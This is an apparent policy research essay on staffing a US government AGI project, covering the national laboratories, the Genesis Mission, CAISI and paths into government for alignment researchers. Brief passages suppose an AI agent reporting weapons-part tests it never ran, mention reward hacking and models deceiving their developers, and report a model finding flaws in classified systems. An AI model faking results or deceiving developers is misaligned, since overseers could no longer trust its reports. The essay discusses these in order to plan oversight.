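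Physicists inside the program also raised the gravest safety question. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer met eight other theorists in Berkeley to plan the bomb. Teller realized that an explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, which might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Oppenheimer took the concern to Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk. More calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the danger had appeared only because his assumptions were so cautious.

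Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the reasoning in a report, LA-602. For the reaction to spread, nitrogen nuclei in each newly heated region of air must release energy by fusing faster than the region loses it, mainly as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, the three men chose the more dangerous assumption, such as an unrealistically high chance that colliding nuclei would react. The calculated losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that a self-propagating reaction was not "likely to be started". The three men still recommended further work at the end of the report, because their argument was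 complex and had little experimental evidence behind it.

LA-602 dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so the program's leaders relied on earlier calculations when they decided to go ahead. Hans Bethe, who had been at the Berkeley meeting, said in an interview that by the time of the test he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that he hadn't thought about the risk that day. High Modernism's *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, which quotes the interview, treats the episode as responsible science, although it notes that Compton had still not been persuaded.

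Ord is more critical because secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and the people who made them wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares the episode with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos scientists expected a five-megaton explosion and got one three times as large. They had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form. Ord would have liked one team to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and another to analyze the problem independently.

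The question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a better parallel for alignment than radiation safety is, since it concerned the basic behavior of the technology. Someone noticed the problem, and the leaders took it seriously, without a safety expert having been placed in the program. The program did lack a checker with no stake in the answer. An official who had joined years earlier might have filled that role, but so might a few outside physicists, whom Oppenheimer could have called in within weeks. Physicists in 1942 could estimate the danger from physics they mostly understood, but nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligent AI. The leaders of an AGI project would therefore rely much more on the judgment of whichever advisers they had.

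### Why an AGI project might recruit differently

People remember these programs because they worked, so it helps to look at Ord's comparison of all five powers that tried to build a bomb during the war. Germany's program had moderate political support in 1939, well before the American program took off, and Japan's had about 100 researchers soon after it started seriously in 1941, but both failed. Ord attributes the German failure partly to a lack of exceptional scientists, since half of the nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. Technical mistakes also contributed. German researchers mismeasured the properties of graphite, abandoned it as a reactor material, and never checked again.

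This history suggests that a crash program can gather experts but can't quickly create them, though it doesn't suggest that those programs failed because they hired people too late. All the scientific work in the Manhattan Project took only 8% of its budget, yet Ord doubts that any of the powers could have found many more elite scientists during the war at any price. If only a few hundred people in the world can do useful alignment research when an AGI project starts, its leaders will have to rely on those people. Training more of them before then would help, wherever they worked until the project began.

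The wartime recruits also had unusually strong reasons to join. Many feared a German bomb, and some had fled from Hitler. A race with China would motivate some AI researchers in the same way, but others were born in China or think racing is the main danger. Security rules are also stricter now. Segrè and Fermi could work on the American bomb before they became citizens, but today an alignment researcher who isn't a US citizen can't get an ordinary clearance.

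The largest difference is where the experts work. In 1942 most leading physicists had university jobs, and their universities could lend them to the government. Los Alamos paid many of them their previous salaries plus two months' pay, because academics were normally paid for ten months of the year. Their equipment could also be moved. A group from Princeton took apart Harvard's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and sent it to New Mexico. The leading AI researchers now work for companies that pay far more than any government could, and they need data centers that can't be moved.

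A government in a hurry would therefore probably contract with the labs, as Warp Speed did with the vaccine makers, and the labs' safety teams would bring their existing habits and reporting lines into the project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of frontier companies already personally make decisions about AI that could harm millions of people. OpenAI or Anthropic may have settled some of the choices that Bush and Groves made for the bomb, such as who can stop the work and whom the safety staff report to, before a government project begins.

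## Would the Department of Energy's laboratories host a government project?

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories look much better suited to checking other people's AI models than to building their own. They are still an obvious place to put a government AGI project, because they have guarded sites, classified supercomputers and long experience with very dangerous technology, including the atomic bomb, which was built at Los Alamos. The Harris brothers concluded that if one department had to oversee such a project, it would probably be the Department of Energy. The department could do that without hosting the project at its laboratories.

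### Government land, contractors' staff

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons and answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the Department of Energy. Most of the other laboratories do mainly open research. The Office of Science oversees ten of them, from single-purpose laboratories such as Fermilab to broad ones such as Argonne, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories*.

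The government owns the laboratories but pays contractors to run nearly all of them. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) traces this arrangement to the years after the Manhattan Project, when officials wanted to control the production of nuclear material without losing the help of universities and industry. The department has about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, including those at weapons plants and cleanup sites. An alignment researcher hired at Livermore would therefore work for a contractor, not as a civil servant.

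According to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to these contractors. They recruit their own staff, and the Department of Energy's *Subpart 970.22—Application of Labor Policies* directs them to base pay on normal practice in industry or universities, subject to the department's review. The department keeps "absolute authority" over security, however. A laboratory might make an offer within weeks, but federal officials would still decide whether to grant the Q clearance that most weapons work requires. A recruit can often do unclassified research while waiting for that decision.

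The laboratories' flexibility in hiring would help a project that recruited late, because a laboratory could probably save some of the months that federal hiring takes before the clearance process begins.

### What the laboratories could offer

Los Alamos already runs a frontier lab's models on a classified machine. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for use by all three weapons laboratories. The models were running on a classified network by August, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and making sure safeguards against biological threats work.

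OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises "careful and selective review" of nuclear security uses, with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. These researchers are close to the kind of experts that advocates want to place in agencies, because they understand the models and can receive classified information, but they work for OpenAI rather than the government.

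The laboratories also help companies test models for nuclear risks. Anthropic says it began working with NNSA on evaluations in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies that October to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Anthropic, NNSA and the laboratories later built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations with a chatbot into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA supplied the warning signs, and the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and says the company already uses the classifier on real conversations.

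At that rate, the classifier would get about a dozen of 300 prompts wrong. In real traffic, even a low rate of false alarms could far outnumber the real ones, because almost nobody who asks about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Still, the project combined NNSA's knowledge of which nuclear questions are dangerous with Anthropic's knowledge of how people talk to its model, and no single organization had both. The classifier is designed to detect people misusing a model, though, which is not alignment work, and it wouldn't reveal a model that was deceiving its developers.

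The weapons laboratories also offer physical security, with armed guards and staff who are used to working under strict rules. But their record is poor in places. Gallo recounts that two Los Alamos hard drives went missing in 2000. In 2004, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partially blinded a student, the laboratory closed for seven months at a cost of $370 million.

Guards also can't protect a network. In 2026 Anthropic and the intelligence agencies tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, and it found weaknesses within hours, an official told Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official cautioned that the model hadn't necessarily been able to exploit the weaknesses in that time. Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the model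 had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems. Finley doesn't identify the systems tested, so the laboratories' systems may be more or less secure. But moving a model to a government site wouldn't by itself protect it from Chinese hackers or stop it from getting out.

The department's most useful asset for a very large project may be its land. In July 2025 it chose four sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and the Savannah River nuclear site, where private developers could build AI data centers and power plants. A government project could therefore use a company-owned building on guarded federal land.

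### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In 2024 the department proposed something closer to a public AI lab, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The laboratories would have prepared their scientific data for AI, built new supercomputers, trained their own large models and studied how to make them trustworthy. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize the work, but Congress didn't pass it. FASST was for science and national security, and AGI was not its stated goal, but it would have given government scientists practice in training large models, which an AGI project would need.

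President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its goal as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy built a shared platform for the mission that gives researchers access to scientific data, computing power and AI tools.

In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). It also named the mission's first 278 projects, which will receive only a small part of the money, since their call for proposals totaled $293 million. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary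 of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* notes that officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that the government is building a new kind of AI. Twelve further awards in October, worth $159 million, went to projects such as simulating a fusion device, enlarging a database of RNA structures and mapping underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. The announcement is titled *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) because agencies now have to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now calls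 Genesis the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" program. Anyone watching federal announcements for the start of an AGI project will have to judge them by the work they fund rather than by their titles.

The laboratories also rely on companies for much of their AI. Eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is about eight times the July funding call, although companies can overstate the value of their own products.

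Genesis could still make a government AGI project easier to start. All 17 laboratories belong to its consortium, along with 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The members' lawyers have already negotiated over data and access, and their scientists have begun working together. Officials who wanted to set up a merged project quickly would probably start with those relationships. They would need far more money, though. Four American companies spent about 70 times the Genesis commitments on AI infrastructure in 2025. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has already had to rebut claims that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

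### How the machines compare

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so Venado can be useful to weapons scientists even though it is much too small to train a frontier model.

| Machine or site | Who runs it | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | About 44,500 |
| Solstice, announced in October 2025 | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 planned |
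| Colossus, as of 2025 | xAI | About 200,000 |
| Project Rainier, as of October 2025 | Amazon, for Anthropic | Nearly 500,000 |

The chips differ in power, so these counts give only a rough idea of the gap. One of Amazon's chips is less powerful than one of the newer Nvidia chips planned for Solstice. The company figures are also more than a year old, and both companies planned to keep building.

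El Capitan was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025 by the usual ranking, but that ranking measures speed at the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations need. AI training mostly uses less precise arithmetic and depends on how many suitable chips can work together on one training run. El Capitan is also already used to simulate nuclear weapons so that the country doesn't have to test them. Solstice would be much more like a company's cluster, and the department planned it as a partnership with companies.

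A government could close the gap by requisitioning chips or using the priority orders that the USCC recommended. It would then need a data center to house them, and taking over a working one would be quicker than having the Department of Energy build one. The GAO has listed the department's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. Gallo notes that in 2025 the GAO was still asking for better monitoring of cost overruns and delays on construction projects.

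### Builders and inspectors

The people who know how to train frontier models work for companies. A laboratory can pay more than the civil service, but the contractor that runs it has to keep costs reasonable and submit to the department's review. In 2025 AI companies reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars, which no laboratory director could justify to a federal auditor. Some people would come for less out of patriotism or curiosity, as the Harris brothers expect, but a project that had to persuade an AI company's staff one at a time would lose months.

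The law also makes the laboratories an awkward place to build AGI. Sixteen of the 17 are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for work that neither the government nor private companies can do as effectively on their own. Before creating a new center, an agency has to show that no existing alternative can meet its need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly alternatives for training frontier models. Congress could waive the rule, or the department could give the work to an existing laboratory, but officials would still have to explain why they weren't buying from the companies.

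The same rules are an advantage for inspecting models. These centers must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and they may handle companies' confidential data because they aren't allowed to use it to compete with those companies. A frontier lab would have more reason to show its training methods to Livermore than to a rival or an auditor that also worked for its rivals.

Critics of the department would expect it to inspect a project slowly. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that officials double-checked decisions that laboratory managers should make themselves. Such checks would be very frustrating in a crash program, but an alignment researcher might welcome them before a dangerous training run.

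### The rival hosts

Company data centers are the strongest alternative to the laboratories because the chips, the models and most of the staff are already there. Officials could send guards and inspectors and require clearances for the most sensitive teams. The government has also shown that it can control a model without moving it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A month earlier, it had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two latest models. The main drawback of using company sites is the weak physical security that the Harris brothers found on their data center tour.

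The Defense Department has the most money and the most experience with large contracts. But it would need the AI companies' cooperation, and it has already fallen out with Anthropic. The department would also have trouble setting up its own laboratory like Los Alamos. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred it from creating new research centers of this kind, and Congress also limits how much work it can order from its existing ten.

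The NSA is the Energy Department's main rival as an inspector, and in late 2026 it was ahead. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that Trump's June order assigned the NSA's director, the Treasury secretary and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests. The energy secretary isn't on that list. The NSA would start from a weak position as a builder because it depends on companies' models, and parts of the agency have already temporarily lost access to one.

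Congress could also create a new agency, as it did for atomic energy after World War II. After debating whether soldiers or civilians should control the technology, in 1946 it gave the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, an ancestor of today's Energy Department. A new agency could have an independent safety board and stopping rules from its first day. But the commission took over a bomb program that had already succeeded, and an AGI agency created in the same way would probably also inherit an existing project, along with the habits of whoever had started it.

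A bill in Congress could strengthen the Energy Department's position. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the department to run an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and Hawley told Roll Call that their bill would make reporting and monitoring mandatory (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). If the bill passed, the department would have a legal right to information that companies now give the NSA voluntarily.

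If the government starts directing the leading AI labs' training by 2028, there is perhaps an 80% chance that most of the training will take place in data centers that companies built and still operate, including any on federal land. There might be a 5% chance that most of it will take place on a machine run by a national laboratory. The national laboratories are much more likely to play a major part in testing or securing the models, with a probability that is probably close to even. A job at a frontier lab is therefore a better choice than one at Los Alamos for someone who wants to be near the training.

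### What a safety researcher could do there now

The laboratories' work that most resembles existing AI safety work is testing models for dangerous knowledge. NNSA and its laboratories have worked with Anthropic to test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI to assess whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Physicists and biologists supply much of the expertise, but the work also needs people who can design tests that a model can't pass or fail by accident, which alignment researchers know how to do.

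Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems. This work is closer to cybersecurity than to alignment, though the two overlap when researchers look for hidden behavior in a trained model.

The most important opening may be in the Genesis Mission's weapons work. NNSA and the Pentagon plan to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. If an agent reported a successful test it had never run, engineers who know metal castings might not think to check for that. An alignment researcher could help decide which of the agents' results people must check by hand. They would work with colleagues who take safety seriously, including Sandia's weapon safety engineers. But they would also be helping to build nuclear weapons,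 which some alignment researchers will refuse to do.

Noncitizens can't get a Q clearance, but some of the science laboratories employ many foreign researchers on open work. Noncitizens can study AI models there, although they would learn little about classified plans. For citizens, Livermore has the advantage of being about an hour's drive from San Francisco. A researcher there could get to know NNSA and still meet people from OpenAI and Anthropic in person, which would help the researcher keep up with the field, since the best models are outside the laboratories.

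## What routes into government are open to AI specialists?

American alignment researchers can work for the government without joining a nuclear weapons laboratory. Since 2021, officials, a national commission and private donors have proposed or opened at least six other routes for AI specialists. Those that opened have mostly been small and short, and none was created for alignment work.

| Route | People | Length of service | Who would sponsor a clearance |
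|---|---|---|---|
| Digital service academy (proposed 2021) | None | Five years, after a four-year degree | The government, during the degree |
| Civilian reserve corps (proposed 2021) | None | At least 38 days a year | The member's agency |
| AI talent surge (2023–24) | More than 200 by July 2024 | Permanent and fixed-term jobs | The hiring agency, if the job required it |
| Horizon fellowship (since 2022) | A small class each year | One or two years | The host agency, if the job required it |
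| Detachment 201 (2025) | Four at the start | About 120 hours a year | The Army |
| US Tech Force (since December 2025) | About 500 by November 2026 | Two years | The host agency, if the job required it |

### An academy and a reserve

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, finished its work in 2021. It considered a lack of skilled people the greatest obstacle to getting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* attributes the shortage less to low pay than to technologists' belief, often correct, that they would struggle to do meaningful work in government with modern tools. Alignment researchers have even more reason to worry about this, because much of their work requires access to the best models.

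The commission proposed a university for civilian technologists, modeled on the military academies. Students would intern at agencies and technology companies and go through the clearance process while they studied, Federal News Network reported. After graduating, they would owe the government five years of work, starting at GS-7, a junior grade. Congress never created the academy. If its first students had enrolled in 2022, they would have graduated in 2026 into jobs too junior to give them the authority to stop a training run.

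The commission also wanted a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and spend at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers in an agency. Two hundred reservists serving the minimum would do about as much work as 33 full-time employees, but the government could call on all 200 in an emergency. The commission warned that part-time staff were "not a substitute" for full-time ones. Congress didn't create the corps either.

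### The surge and the losses that followed

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began a hiring drive that the White House called a talent surge. By July 2024, the White House had counted more than 200 hires. They joined many departments, mainly to help agencies use AI and carry out the order.

Many were still on probation when Trump took office in January 2025, and probationary employees are the easiest federal workers to fire. The new administration dismissed thousands of them across the government that February. It also turned the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, into the Department of Government Efficiency, and 21 of the team's staff resigned together. In March it closed 18F, another in-house technology team.

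Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost at least 998 employees in the administration's first year, including resignations, layoffs and transfers. That was over a third of the workforce. In May 2026 the agency's acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people while the president's budget proposed eliminating up to 766 jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

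This is a problem for the placement argument, which depends on people staying in their posts until a project starts. A specialist who joined in 2023 to be ready for a project in 2027 could easily have been out of government by spring 2025. But some of the surge survived. The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Those fellows must have started in 2024, before the change of administration.

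### Part-time officers and two-year engineers

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. The Army expected about 120 hours a year from each. Together that comes to about 12 weeks of one person's full-time work, which is enough to advise generals but not to run a testing program.

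The detachment shows that the government can give people from frontier labs a formal position very quickly when senior officials want them. It also drew complaints about conflicts of interest, because the officers' companies sell to the military or would like to. None of the four officers was known mainly for alignment work.

The US Tech Force is much larger. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years, with a planned first class of 1,000. By May 2026, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

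The program took half a year to get its first 60 people working, then added nearly 90 a month. A government that started recruiting for an AGI project from scratch might see a similar pattern, with an even longer delay for security clearances. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that onboarding Tech Force recruits took a long time. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal cloud security program, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. The government then temporarily put him on leave.

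The Pentagon has its own version, War Force, which also offers young recruits two-year posts and promises access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). Its purpose is to help the military adopt AI, but a recruit could still learn how the Pentagon works and, in the right job, leave with a clearance that remains useful for several years.

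These recruits may find it hard to stay. A bill introduced in the House in November would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Without a change like that, a person who joined Tech Force at the start of 2027 would finish at the end of 2028, possibly just as a project was starting.

Scott Kupor, who runs Tech Force, would be well placed to recruit for a government AGI project because he is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. But that task force has no legal powers, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

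### Fellows and their donors

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, is the best-known source of AI fellows in Washington. It pays people with technical knowledge to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years. The host agency has to sponsor any security clearance, and it has little reason to wait eight months for the clearance if the person will leave after a year.

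In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying fellows in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and in congressional offices working on AI rules. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also thought the resulting rules might favor the leading labs, some of which had ties to the foundation. Horizon denied steering its fellows' work.

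Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, so outside funding isn't unusual. Criticism of it still has some force, because donors can influence policy by choosing whom to fund, even if they never give fellows instructions. A coordinated effort to put AI safety people into intelligence agencies would look much worse, especially if its organizers kept it quiet, and outlets such as Politico would likely report on it.

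### The American and British institutes

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, is the most natural place in the American government for an alignment researcher to work. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and officials renamed it again in the fall of 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. One of its teams studies reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

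According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads the government's unclassified evaluations and develops test methods with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, where national security experts from across the government give feedback on the tests, NIST said in May. An alignment researcher at the center could therefore get to know security officials without working for them.

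But the center had only about $15 million for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that summer, reported that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which helps explain its enthusiasm for a bigger center, but its account of how little influence the center had is harder to dismiss. The center had apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the administration restricted access to it, yet the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders, none of whom were legally required to listen to the center's experts.

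The center is also hard to join. At the end of September, all six of its teams were "not hiring at this time", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, and its jobs are open only to US citizens. It has offered guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits, which might suit someone who wants to keep their current job.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the center's staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence, and the center still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

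The move may well make outsiders trust the center's findings less. But for someone deciding where to work, it is evidence that people can influence secret decisions without already being in a security agency, because some officials from a small civilian testing office were about to work closer to the president than almost anyone at the NSA.

Britain's AI Security Institute has closer ties to the intelligence agencies. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute, and none found by the American one, in documents published with recent models. The British institute can't compel a lab to do anything either, but it combines technical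 skill, ministers' attention and links to the intelligence agencies in one civilian body.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. He had done alignment research at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, so he was the kind of person advocates of early placement want in government.

The department explained briefly that it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing his new-employee paperwork, and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns's time at Anthropic was publicly known, so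 either nobody had checked or someone senior objected late.

The Post's account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the circumstances. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic that spring, and David Sacks, then still at the White House, had accused the company in 2025 of stirring up fear to win favorable regulations.

Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official then said that his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary, asking why both men had left and warning that the lack of a permanent director was dangerous.

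Political loyalty matters in the security agencies too. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 after Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, questioned his loyalty.

Technical staff below the director seem to have safer jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, negotiated its early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025, two weeks into the new administration, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Christiano joined in 2024 despite reported objections from NIST staff to his links with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. He was still there in July 2026, after both Kelly and Burns had gone. His is only one case, but it suggests that an expert who hopes to stay until a project starts should avoid the top job, although less visible posts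 usually come with less power.

### Who would sponsor a reserve?

A reserve would avoid some of these problems because its members would keep their careers outside government and wouldn't have to hold on to a federal job through every change of administration. The Institute for Law & AI's version would also vet them in advance, but an agency would still have to sponsor each clearance.

The rule that stops contractors from stockpiling cleared employees doesn't apply to agencies. However, the 1995 executive order on access to secrets allows agencies to request clearances only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need". An agency would have trouble showing such a need for 200 people who might work on a project that doesn't exist yet. If reservists under the commission's design spent some of their 38 days a year on classified testing, they would need clearances for that work and would still have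 them if a project began.

The NSA has the most classified testing. CAISI might be a better sponsor, since its agreements with the labs allow classified tests and its staff can recognize a good alignment researcher. CAISI would first need more money and a stable director. In either case, the managers of an AGI project would decide whether to admit each reservist to its compartments.

People from the frontier labs would also face conflict-of-interest law. The commission wanted reservists to be special government employees, a category for part-time and temporary officials. Federal law generally forbids such employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or their outside employer's without a waiver. An OpenAI researcher with stock in the company would need a waiver before reviewing almost any important decision about an AGI project. Researchers from universities and nonprofits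 would be easier to use, though they usually know less about the newest models.

A reserve whose members regularly did classified work could probably supply dozens of experts within a few weeks. A reserve that existed only on paper would provide just a list of names, but that would still save time, as Denniston's list did in 1939. Neither kind would ensure that an expert was present when officials first discussed the project. This is the best argument for creating a few permanent posts, but it doesn't justify creating hundreds.

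### If the labs' own staff become the insiders

All of these routes involve joining the government, but a government AGI project would probably come to the labs, so alignment researchers working there would be insiders from the first day. They would already know the training methods, test results and managers, and they could have spent the previous years doing research at a lab's salary.

The labs' knowledge advantage is growing. Frazier (2026) reports in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that lab researchers use models months ahead of the public's. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labor. Frazier and his co-author, Bharat Chandar, regard this concentration of expertise as a danger to society, and both turned down the chance to join a lab. Still, their evidence suggests that a lab is the better place to learn. An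 alignment researcher who left for the NSA in 2023 would have missed most of what the field has discovered since, unless the agency gave them unusually good access.

The labs are also hiring people who know the government. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies, and its advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes these hires, drawing on a Financial Times investigation.

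These recruits weaken the claim that a project would lack people who could talk to both sides. But they work mostly on security, and those at Anthropic monitor the company's own staff in "internal risk" roles. In a merged project, officials might well ask such people which alignment researchers to trust.

The labs' alignment teams may also be weaker by the time a project starts. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Many of the remaining researchers hold shares that will gain value if training goes ahead, which makes their advice to continue less convincing. And if the government excluded Anthropic because of its quarrel with the company, it would lose one of the world's largest groups of alignment researchers.

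NSCAI gave another reason for having experts in government, warning that agencies that relied entirely on contractors for digital skills would eventually understand the technology too poorly to buy it well. An official who can't tell a good safety case from a bad one will have to accept whatever the lab's managers say about it. The lab's alignment staff can't fully solve that problem because they work for the same managers.

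If the government starts directing the labs' training, there is perhaps a 75% chance that most of the project's alignment researchers will come from the companies. A few experts already in government would have their best opportunity to influence the project's terms before those researchers arrived, while officials were still negotiating. They could ask for the labs' safety teams to keep their staff and computing power, for foreign researchers to keep as much access as possible, and for alignment researchers to have a way to report problems without going through their employers.

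## How much can a mid-level official change in a classified program?

An alignment specialist who joined an agency a few years before an AGI project would probably still be a mid-level official when it began, meaning a civil servant, military officer or laboratory manager below the political appointees and agency heads. The administrators who shaped the Manhattan Project ranked much higher. People lower down have also changed secret programs, mostly when they wanted better equipment and had the right to withhold a signature. They have rarely persuaded a program's leaders to give up something those leaders wanted.

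### How people below the top get their way

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) offers three explanations of the American blockade of Cuba. In the first, the government acts like a single person who picks the best response to the Soviet missiles. In the second, the government's actions depend on the large organizations below the president, which mostly do what their existing plans and routines allow. In the third, officials who want different things bargain with each other and may end up with a policy that none of them proposed.

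Kennedy's decision not to order an air strike on the missiles in Cuba shows how much routine work can matter. The Air Force told him it couldn't be sure of destroying them all. Allison argues that this was partly because its officers had classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian specialists who looked again in the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, thought a limited strike had a good chance of working.

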